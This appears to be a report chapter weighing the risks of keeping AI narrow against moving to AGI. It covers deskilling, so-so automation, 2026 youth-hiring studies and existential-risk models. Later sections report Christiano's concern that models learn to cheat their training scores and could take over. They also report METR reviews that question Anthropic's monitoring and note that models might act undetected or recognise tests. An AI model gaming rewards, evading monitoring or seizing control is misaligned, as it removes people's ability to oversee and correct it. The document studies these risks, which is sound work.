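The study shows that detection fell, but not that lost skill was the cause. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else that changed over the winter may explain the drop. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' rate without it a few months earlier. Trials have generally found that AI raises detection, so this suggests that the patients or the workload had also changed. Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got used to the AI directing their attention, a habit they could probably correct more quickly than they could regain a lost skill.

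A later experiment avoided the first of these problems by assigning people at random. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, working with Anthropic, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The AI group was not significantly faster. Participants who asked the AI to explain things did better than those who had it write the code. The experiment measured beginners' initial learning in a single short session and did not test whether experts forget what they know.

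The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in a 1983 paper on factory automation. Designers automate the easy work and leave people to take over when something goes wrong, but people kept in practice by doing the easy work. If an insurance adjuster handles 1,000 claims a year and AI takes over the easiest 900, the adjuster will be left with the 100 most difficult claims and will need ten years to handle as many as they used to handle in one.

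This problem is worst if AI stops improving when it can handle most cases but still sometimes fails. People then remain responsible for taking over but get too little practice to stay competent. They would not need to take over from a system that never failed, and they would get plenty of practice if there were no system. Employers could have staff do some cases without AI, as airlines have pilots practise in simulators, but this costs money and helps only when the system fails. If few employers do it, the people formally in charge may become unable to overrule the machine and so gradually lose influence over decisions.

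### Automation that replaces workers but saves little

In a 2019 paper, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argued that workers should worry less about brilliant technologies than about "so-so" ones, which are just good enough to replace people but barely more productive. Automation affects employment in two opposing ways, as *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), also explains. It replaces workers, but it can also raise productivity, which makes goods cheaper or incomes higher and so increases demand for labour. So-so automation replaces workers just as much but raises productivity very little, so it creates little new demand for labour.

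Suppose an insurer pays 100 claims staff $50,000 a year each. It could replace 60 of them, whose pay totals $3 million, with AI and keep the other 40 to check the AI's work and handle exceptions.

| | AI costs $2.9 million a year | AI costs $0.3 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs replaced | 60 | 60 |
| Annual saving | $0.1 million | $2.7 million |
| Jobs the saving could pay for | 2 | 54 |

The insurer would buy the AI in either case. The saving goes to customers as lower prices or to shareholders as profit, and when they spend it, they create work elsewhere. The last row shows the most work this spending could create, because it is calculated as if the whole saving went to wages. It doesn't count the people the AI supplier employs.

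If AI stopped improving soon after companies began to adopt it, the economy could stay in the first column. The 60 jobs would be gone, but without the large savings that further progress might have brought. If AI became more reliable, the insurer could also save on checking, and people might buy more insurance if it became cheaper.

But the argument doesn't show that workers would be better off if AI went further. More capable AI would also threaten the 40 remaining jobs and many of the jobs that displaced staff might move into. With AGI, much of the extra spending could go to machines instead of people. Society would be richer and could share the gains, but most people might no longer get their share through wages.

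AI could become cheaper even if its abilities stopped improving. The cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year, according to the Epoch AI estimate given earlier. At that rate, the insurer's bill would drop from $2.9 million to about $0.2 million in a year. So-so automation would last longest where most of the expense is human checking, which doesn't get cheaper with computing, or where a company shifts the burden to its customers. For example, an insurer might find a bad automated phone line profitable even if each caller wastes an hour on it.

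A survey of some 7,000 French firms, reported by Genre and Parpais for the Banque de France, the French central bank, gives some support to the worry. In early 2026, two-thirds of the firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI, mainly in support functions, but productivity gains had been limited. Over the next three years the firms expected larger gains and a moderately negative effect on employment, but no significant fall in their selling prices. If prices don't fall, customers will have no extra money to spend, and any new jobs will depend on what owners and the remaining staff do with the gains. But these are only expectations, and competition could force prices down.

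Economists disagree about how much AI will raise productivity. Acemoglu's models imply much lower productivity growth than the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson's do, according to Fortune (2026).

### The employment evidence of 2026

Brynjolfsson's own research produced the most widely cited evidence that some people are already losing jobs to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examined payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026. It found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the sample had grown by about 6% since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations that are most exposed to AI, those with the most tasks that language models could do or speed up.

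Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). About half of this gap comes from growth in the other jobs, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers were laid off. Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people. It was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where AI mostly assists.

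Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education and is smaller in national surveys, and some of the differences began before ChatGPT. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied 243 million hiring records from four English-speaking countries and found that the effect of AI largely disappears once they separate it from that of remote work (summarised in HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*). Jobs that people can do from home are often the same ones that language models can help with, so the two effects are hard to tell apart. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their gap persists after they account for remote work. But their records include only firms that were in the sample throughout, so the difference in results could come from the data as well as the method.

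French results from October are similar to the American ones. *Generative AI*, a study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the reduction at 75,000 contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Fewer people were also leaving such contracts, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. An employer can keep the same headcount while hiring less if fewer of its staff leave, but graduates looking for a first job are worse off.

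Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for the fall in youth hiring in Canada (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). Consistent with this, *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) found the weakness concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20% by the middle of the year. Teenagers mostly work in shops and restaurants, not in the office jobs where AI is most useful. The Bank of Canada, however, found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations had more trouble finding work than those in less exposed ones, while job losses and resignations stayed about equal between the two groups. Its measurements start in 2019, so part of the change may predate generative AI.

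Goldman Sachs's December figures, a direct count of layoffs, show that American companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The count leaves out jobs that companies never advertised, which is where the American and French studies found most of the effect. It may also include layoffs that companies would have made anyway but preferred to blame on AI. In June, Goldman used a model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries. In another count, employers blamed AI for 38,579 planned cuts in May but only 1,265 in October, so there is no steady upward trend.

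Goldman also estimates that employment in construction linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Subtracting the layoffs from this figure would not give AI's net effect on employment, because the layoff figure is a count of announcements and the construction figure is an estimate of extra growth. The construction jobs will end when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off graphic designers can take them.

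None of the 2026 studies finds a large fall in total employment, and the American and French studies and the Bank of Canada all find that hiring has changed more than dismissals. The main dispute is over how much of that change AI caused. The studies also can't show whether the automation is so-so, since that depends on productivity. Acemoglu and Restrepo would predict weak hiring with little gain in productivity from so-so automation, but the same pattern could also appear before companies have learned to use a useful technology well.

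### Whether slow automation lets people adapt

Many economists think slow, partial automation is the easiest kind to live with. In a memo for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, Wyonch (2026) argues that jobs are rarely automated as fully as they could be, and that labour markets change faster than forecasters of mass unemployment expect. Workers can retrain, schools can change what they teach, and governments can see which occupations are shrinking before the losses become severe. Wyonch accepts that the transition is not painless.

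Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers with 40-year careers, so that about 2,500 retire each year. If AI removes a fifth of the jobs over 20 years, the occupation loses 1,000 jobs a year, which is fewer than the number of retirements, so employers can avoid dismissing anyone. If the same cuts take four years, the occupation loses 5,000 jobs a year, and employers would have to dismiss 2,500 people a year even if they hired no one.

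People who lose their jobs often suffer for years, and a slower change would spare many workers this by avoiding dismissals. Goldman found in October that AI layoffs were starting to cause lasting harm, as earlier technological disruptions had over the past 40 years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers aged 35 and over were the worst affected and that finding a new job took about five weeks longer.

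Cutting jobs by leaving vacancies unfilled would be harder on young people. In the 20-year case, no one is dismissed, but employers fill only 1,500 of the 2,500 vacancies each year, so openings fall by 40%. Young people can choose another occupation more easily than a 50-year-old can, if other occupations are hiring. But if employers cut junior jobs first because AI does the routine work, they will later have fewer experienced people to check its output.

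## Whether staying narrow could be as dangerous as going further

Several researchers argue that AI well short of superintelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Examples include extinction, a permanent worldwide dictatorship, and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. People who want AI to stay narrow usually assume instead that its worst harms would be like lost jobs, wrongful debts and market crashes, which can ruin lives but which countries have survived. They think more general AI, by contrast, might end human control of the future.

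### Many small harms instead of one large one

Most accounts of existential risk from AI describe a single sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing power. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this decisive risk and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until it can no longer withstand a shock. Climate change is similar, since each emission does almost nothing by itself but the total may do irreversible damage.

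Accumulative risk develops in four steps. First, separate AI systems cause local problems, such as a flood of fake videos or a faulty trading program. The problems then spread to other systems that depend on the same information, money or infrastructure. Next, the problems make one another worse, as when people who no longer trust the news also ignore official advice during a bank run. Finally, the weakened society passes a threshold, and an event it could once have withstood causes a collapse.

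Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and they drift into wars.

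The AI in this story is not very narrow, because it maintains and improves itself and does a large share of the world's work. Kasirzadeh adds in a note that her argument also holds for narrower systems with extreme, uncontrollable abilities in particular fields. That is plausible for the early steps of the story, since a program that only makes fake videos can damage trust, and one that only finds software flaws can help black out a city.

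The weakest premise is that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one place spreads everywhere. Her example, COVID-19, is better evidence that shocks spread quickly than that they last. The world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020 and grew by about 6% the next year, partly because the connections that spread the virus also carried vaccines and money.

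A simple model shows what the accumulative argument needs. Suppose AI adds a fixed amount of damage each year and society repairs a fixed share of whatever damage is outstanding. The damage grows until the yearly repairs equal the yearly additions:

long-run damage = yearly damage ÷ share repaired each year

If AI adds 2 points of damage a year and society repairs 20% of the total each year, the damage levels off at 10 points. If a collapse takes 50 points, this society won't collapse however long the harms continue. But if the share repaired falls to 4%, the damage from the same harms eventually reaches 50 points. Harms can therefore accumulate into a catastrophe only if they are very large or also damage society's ability to repair them.

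### Crises that weaken the response to other crises

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025) tries to show how AI could damage that ability. Bales argues that AI will cause several different harms, that these harms will interact and do much more damage together than they would separately, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe. A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact in this way.

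The second claim is the most original part. Bales describes four ways in which AI could leave society less able to deal with problems in general:

- Unemployment and inequality could turn people against their government and lead to chronic unrest.
- Constant cyberattacks and other emergencies could exhaust the institutions that respond to them, as COVID-19 did to British hospitals at its worst.
- Rich people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power would have the least reason to act.
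- Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is.

All four could happen with narrow AI, and any of them would lower the share of damage that society repairs. But Bales deliberately looks only at how things might go wrong. He compares this to how NASA studies possible failures before a space mission without claiming that they will happen. He leaves out how AI could strengthen institutions, and mentions only in a note that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, which would reduce other harms.

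The step from a severe crisis to an existential one is the weakest, and Bales calls it speculative. He suggests that a few people or countries could gain so much power that nobody could ever remove them, that institutions could hand most decisions to AI, or that AI could seize power from a society too weakened to resist. The last two outcomes need AI that is better or cheaper than people at a very wide range of tasks, and Bales assumes that AI will keep improving towards that. Only the concentration of power seems possible with narrow AI. A dictator with automated surveillance and weapons would need fewer loyal police officers and soldiers, but would still need enough people to run the rest of the state.

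### Losing influence by degrees

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) presents another theory of gradual catastrophe. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well mainly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so even autocrats have a reason to educate their subjects and keep them fairly content. Voting and boycotts matter too, but they work partly because governments and companies need the people who vote and boycott.

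If AI did the work instead, these incentives would weaken. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies and governments that kept people in charge would lose to competitors that didn't, and the winners could use their wealth to change the law in their favour. Over years or decades, people would lose their influence over what happened to them, even if no AI system rebelled. In the worst case, they might be unable to afford food or land.

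Kulveit and colleagues' theory is about AI that gradually becomes general, though the word "incremental" in their paper's subtitle can make it sound like a theory about narrow AI. They point out that earlier machines automated specific tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and that displaced workers moved to other tasks. They expect AI to be different because it could compete with people across nearly all mental work.

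The argument's weakest premise for narrow AI is therefore that machines replace people almost everywhere. Wages make up about 60% of the American economy. If AI took over a quarter of paid work and nothing else changed, wages would still make up about 45%, and the government would still depend heavily on workers. In a simplified model that the paper illustrates, wages even rise early in automation. They then collapse before automation is complete, so AI would not have to do everything to cause the problem. Partial automation could stop before or after wages began to fall.

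Oil-producing countries offer a partial test of the theory, since their governments can fund themselves with oil money instead of taxes. Saudi Arabia holds no national elections, which fits the theory. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them, so institutions can outlast some of the government's dependence on its citizens that helped create them. The test is only partial because Norway still needs people to do nearly all its other work.

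### Catastrophes that start with a narrow system

A narrow system might also cause a sudden catastrophe. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) covers only possible disasters that would end civilisation or kill everyone, and sorts them by how capable the AI is and by who or what causes the harm. It gives narrow AI its own class, separate from AI at or slightly above human level and from AI that has taken over the world.

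The entries for narrow AI include accidents in critical infrastructure, the misuse of biotechnology, help with inventing other weapons of mass destruction, and a military lead so large that one country could dominate all the others. The next row, for slightly more advanced systems, adds swarms of small killer drones and a robotic army that receives a wrong command. Turchin and Denkenberger also note that methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not work on narrow systems, because these depend mostly on the people who use them.

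They focus most on a computer virus with some AI in it. Such a virus could write convincing e-mails, adapt to many kinds of machine and spread without understanding anything else. It would do little harm on a laptop, but it could turn cars, drones and household robots into weapons. They expect the danger to grow if superintelligence arrives late and AI stays narrow for longer, because the world will have more machines for a virus to take over.

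This scenario depends on billions of dangerous machines sharing enough flaws for one virus to control them. Manufacturers would have to connect those machines to the internet and leave them open to attack for years, even while AI was helping defenders find flaws. An attack might kill many people in cities but miss those living far from any robot. Turchin and Denkenberger don't estimate how likely each disaster is, so their table lists possibilities to investigate but can't show that narrow AI is as dangerous as the more capable kinds.

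### Whether societies would recover

People have recovered from disasters as large as the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's population in the 14th century. The population returned to its earlier level within roughly two centuries. An existential catastrophe would have to be worse than that, or prevent recovery in some new way. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses a lower threshold for catastrophe, which includes several million deaths or severe disruption of the world's social and political order. Narrow AI could plausibly cause harm on that scale, for example through an engineered epidemic or a war that starts with a false alarm.

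Societies also react before a disaster is complete. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team for describing only feedback that makes things worse. In their scenarios, people mostly watch as their society declines. Historically, people have usually fought back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI, and this November American voters rejected data centres in almost every ballot measure.

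Resistance doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Jedlička admits that the machine-breaking often had little lasting effect, and expects AI to cause serious social conflict, perhaps before the technology itself does much damage. Such conflict could become another of the crises that Bales describes, but it makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely. Europe, China and the United States regulate AI very differently, so one region might avoid a mistake that ruins another and could later help it recover.

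The strongest argument that narrow AI could cause permanent harm is therefore that a dictatorship could use it to prevent resistance. Surveillance can identify opponents before they organise, which removes the correction Jedlička relies on. Even then, the regime would have to control every country, or at least be safe from those it didn't control, and survive its leaders' deaths and quarrels for centuries.

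### The danger of going further

The case that more general AI would be worse gained a prominent supporter in November. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, invented the method of training AI from human feedback, and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) reports that Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and make the important decisions, and a person has as little chance of stopping them as of stopping the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

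Christiano worries that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to cheat the scoring. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), Christiano said a week later that the risk of a takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He said it would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three unless the industry slows. If only a superintelligent system could take over, these figures imply that building one in a race would bring a more than 30% risk of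 a takeover.

These are one expert's personal judgements, and Christiano stressed that he was not speaking for the board. They also depend on very fast progress. Someone who agrees with Naam that there is no runaway acceleration would expect a much lower risk next year, though not necessarily once superintelligence arrives. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that Christiano thinks no current method has a better than even chance of making a superintelligence controllable. He hopes that AI systems will find the solution themselves as they improve. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks could take six to 12 months, but he doesn't propose to keep AI narrow forever.

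#### Safety that depends on weak models

Today's models seem less dangerous than the ones Christiano fears. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that people did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from the models had been low as of July. But their main reason, that the models' abilities were limited, is not very comforting. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training methods.

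They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly quick and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

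Finding that a model is too weak to do great harm tells us little about its successor. If that weakness is our only protection, we could lose it when a stronger model arrives, even if nothing else has changed. A safeguard that works against strong models as well as weak ones would still protect us. By METR's latest estimate of the trend, the length of task that the best models can complete would have grown about 2.5-fold between mid-July and early December.

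Evaluators may also fail to notice when the protection ends. Anthropic lists as limitations of its analysis that models might act undetected or recognise tests better than it believes, and that their abilities might change suddenly as they grow. Kinniment and colleagues found in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. In another review that month, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating research.

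The safety argument for a plateau is strong. If models stopped improving, they would mostly remain unable to cause harms they had been too weak to cause, and researchers would have time to work out how to control stronger models. The protection would be incomplete, because better software, more copies or wider access could still make the same models more dangerous.

The argument doesn't apply to every way of staying narrow. A very capable model keeps its other abilities even if an insurer uses it only for claims. Safety would then depend on the model's training and the restrictions around it, and the October review found both protections unconvincing. A rule that limits how people use AI therefore protects much less than one that limits what developers build.

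### State risk and step risk

Narrow AI might be dangerous for as long as AI stays narrow, while the move to AGI or superintelligence might be dangerous mainly during the transition. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the first kind of danger a state risk and the second a step risk. A state risk grows with the time spent in a condition, as the risk of an asteroid strike does for a species that can't deflect one. A step risk comes from a transition and ends with it. Leaving a dangerous state sooner reduces the state risk, but rushing a transition doesn't necessarily reduce the step risk, just as running twice as fast across a minefield doesn't halve the danger.

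Suppose, purely for illustration, that a world that stays with narrow AI faces a 0.2% chance of existential catastrophe each year. Its chance of surviving 50 years is 0.998^50, or about 90.5%, so the total risk is about 9.5%. Suppose also that moving to AGI carries a one-time risk of 10% and that success ends the yearly risk for good. The two choices are then almost equally dangerous over 50 years, and staying narrow becomes more dangerous after about 53 years.

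The result changes a lot if AGI doesn't end the yearly risk or if waiting makes the transition safer. In the last two rows, people wait 20 years and AGI then ends the yearly risk.

| Choice | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|
| Stay narrow throughout | 9.5% |
| Build AGI now, which ends the yearly risk | 10.0% |
| Build AGI now, which halves the yearly risk | 14.4% |
| Build AGI now, which leaves the yearly risk unchanged | 18.6% |
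| Wait 20 years, transition risk still 10% | 13.5% |
| Wait 20 years, transition risk down to 4% | 7.8% |

#### If AGI leaves the yearly risk in place

AGI could reduce the yearly risk by developing vaccines quickly, securing software or helping governments avoid wars. Turchin and Denkenberger list the absence of advanced AI in their table of dangers because it would leave other catastrophic risks uncontrolled. But countries with AGI could still fight a nuclear war, and people would still have copies of today's protein-design tools. AGI could also add a new yearly risk, since each year somebody might misuse it or build a version that nobody can control. If so, the transition to AGI would carry a one-time risk and also begin a more dangerous state.

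#### If waiting makes the transition safer

Waiting helps only if people use the time to make the transition safer. In the example, each year of delay adds a 0.2% risk, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the transition risk by about 0.18 percentage points. After 20 years, the transition risk would have to be below 6.3%. This seems achievable if researchers are making steady progress on controlling AI. It is less likely if they have only weak models to study, or if rivals secretly accumulate chips and then race.

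If people keep AI narrow for 50 years and then take the same step anyway, with its 10% risk, the total risk is 18.6%. Taking the step at once would have been safer unless the wait had reduced the transition risk to about 0.5%. A permanent stop needs only a low yearly risk, but a temporary pause also needs a plan for making the next step safer.

#### How high the yearly risk is

The comparison depends on the 0.2% yearly risk, which nobody can measure. In 2020 Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following century at one in six, with one in ten coming from AI whose goals conflict with ours. If the risks are independent, the other risks total about 7.4% a century, or 0.08% a year. At that rate, waiting would take about 137 years to become as risky as a 10% step. Ord's figures are also personal judgements, and narrow AI tools released since then may have raised the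 yearly risk. But even at 0.2% a year, a 30% step like the one implied by Christiano's figures would carry as much risk as about 178 years of waiting.

Experience won't settle this question soon. A world with a 0.2% yearly risk has about a 90% chance of getting through 50 years safely, and one with a 0.02% yearly risk has about a 99% chance, so 50 safe years would hardly help anyone tell which world they were in.

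The yearly risk could also change. If better defences cut it by 5% every year from a start of 0.2%, the total would never exceed about 4%. If it rose as more dangerous machines and design tools spread, as Turchin and Denkenberger's virus scenario suggests, the total risk from staying narrow could pass the 10% risk of going further much sooner. Spending on DNA screening and software security could therefore affect the comparison more than the decision about AGI does.

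### What people would lose by waiting

The comparison so far counts only catastrophes, but staying narrow would also mean giving up whatever good AGI or superintelligence might do. Bostrom considers this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which focuses on the interests of people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because everyone alive will die of something if medicine doesn't improve.

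In Bostrom's simplest calculation, people today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could prevent ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy young adult, they might expect about 1,400 more years. Building it would then increase the average person's expected lifespan as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 97%:

1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

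In Bostrom's fuller models, safety improves with time, and in many of them the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He does not conclude that developers should race, but he also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

The difference from the earlier example comes mostly from ordinary deaths. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of everyone alive. For a person who expects superintelligence to prevent such deaths, these deaths act like an extra state risk more than three times as large as the 0.2%. Each year of waiting would then have to cut the transition risk by about 0.8 percentage points instead of 0.18.

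Critics can first object that the calculation counts only people alive now. When individuals die, others are still born, but extinction would prevent all later generations. Bostrom's own 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, argued that if future people count equally, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The two papers don't contradict each other, because they start from different views about whose interests matter. But someone who cares even moderately about future generations will accept much less risk than the 2026 calculation allows.

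The 1,400-year figure is also very uncertain. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%. Narrow AI could provide some of the same benefit, as AlphaFold already helps researchers develop drugs. If narrow tools alone added 10 of those 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would fall further, to about 17%. Much of what people hope for from AGI is medical, so how much they would lose by waiting depends heavily on how well specialised medical tools progress.

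An 80-year-old with cancer might reasonably accept a large risk for a chance of a cure, while a healthy 20-year-old has much more to lose. Averaging over everyone alive hides this disagreement. The few companies making the decision have not asked for either person's consent, and nobody could opt out of a failed attempt to build superintelligence the way a patient can refuse surgery.

### Whether existential risk distracts from present harm

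Some critics think this comparison draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) separates observable harms, such as lost jobs, bias and the concentration of computing power in a few companies, from speculative ones, such as a hostile superintelligence. El Louadi argues that talk of extinction diverts money and political attention to the speculative harms, and that it lets the largest companies present themselves as the only ones who can keep AI safe, which helps them avoid stricter rules on competition and privacy.

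Part of this argument is now out of date. El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that models remained narrow and that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement in AI. Models have since proved famous theorems, and AI now does a growing share of AI research, though people still direct it. The lack of evidence in 2025 was also a weak reason to dismiss a danger that people expected from later systems. But the point about companies' interests doesn't depend on these claims. A developer that warns about dangerous AI while selling it may benefit from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

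In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, that tested whether reading about existential risks from AI distracts the public from its immediate harms. Participants who read about existential risks became more worried about catastrophe but remained just as worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. They were generally more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence that ordinary readers aren't distracted, but the experiments didn't test how politicians divide their time or foundations their grants.

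If accumulative risk is real, the two concerns overlap, because reducing fraud, surveillance and wrongful accusations would also make a collapse less likely. Kasirzadeh therefore wants regulators in different fields to share information about how harms combine, with central oversight of the most advanced systems. But the two concerns sometimes call for different measures. A cap on the size of training runs would not help a family that an automated system has wrongly accused of fraud, and giving that family a right to appeal would not stop a company from building superintelligence.
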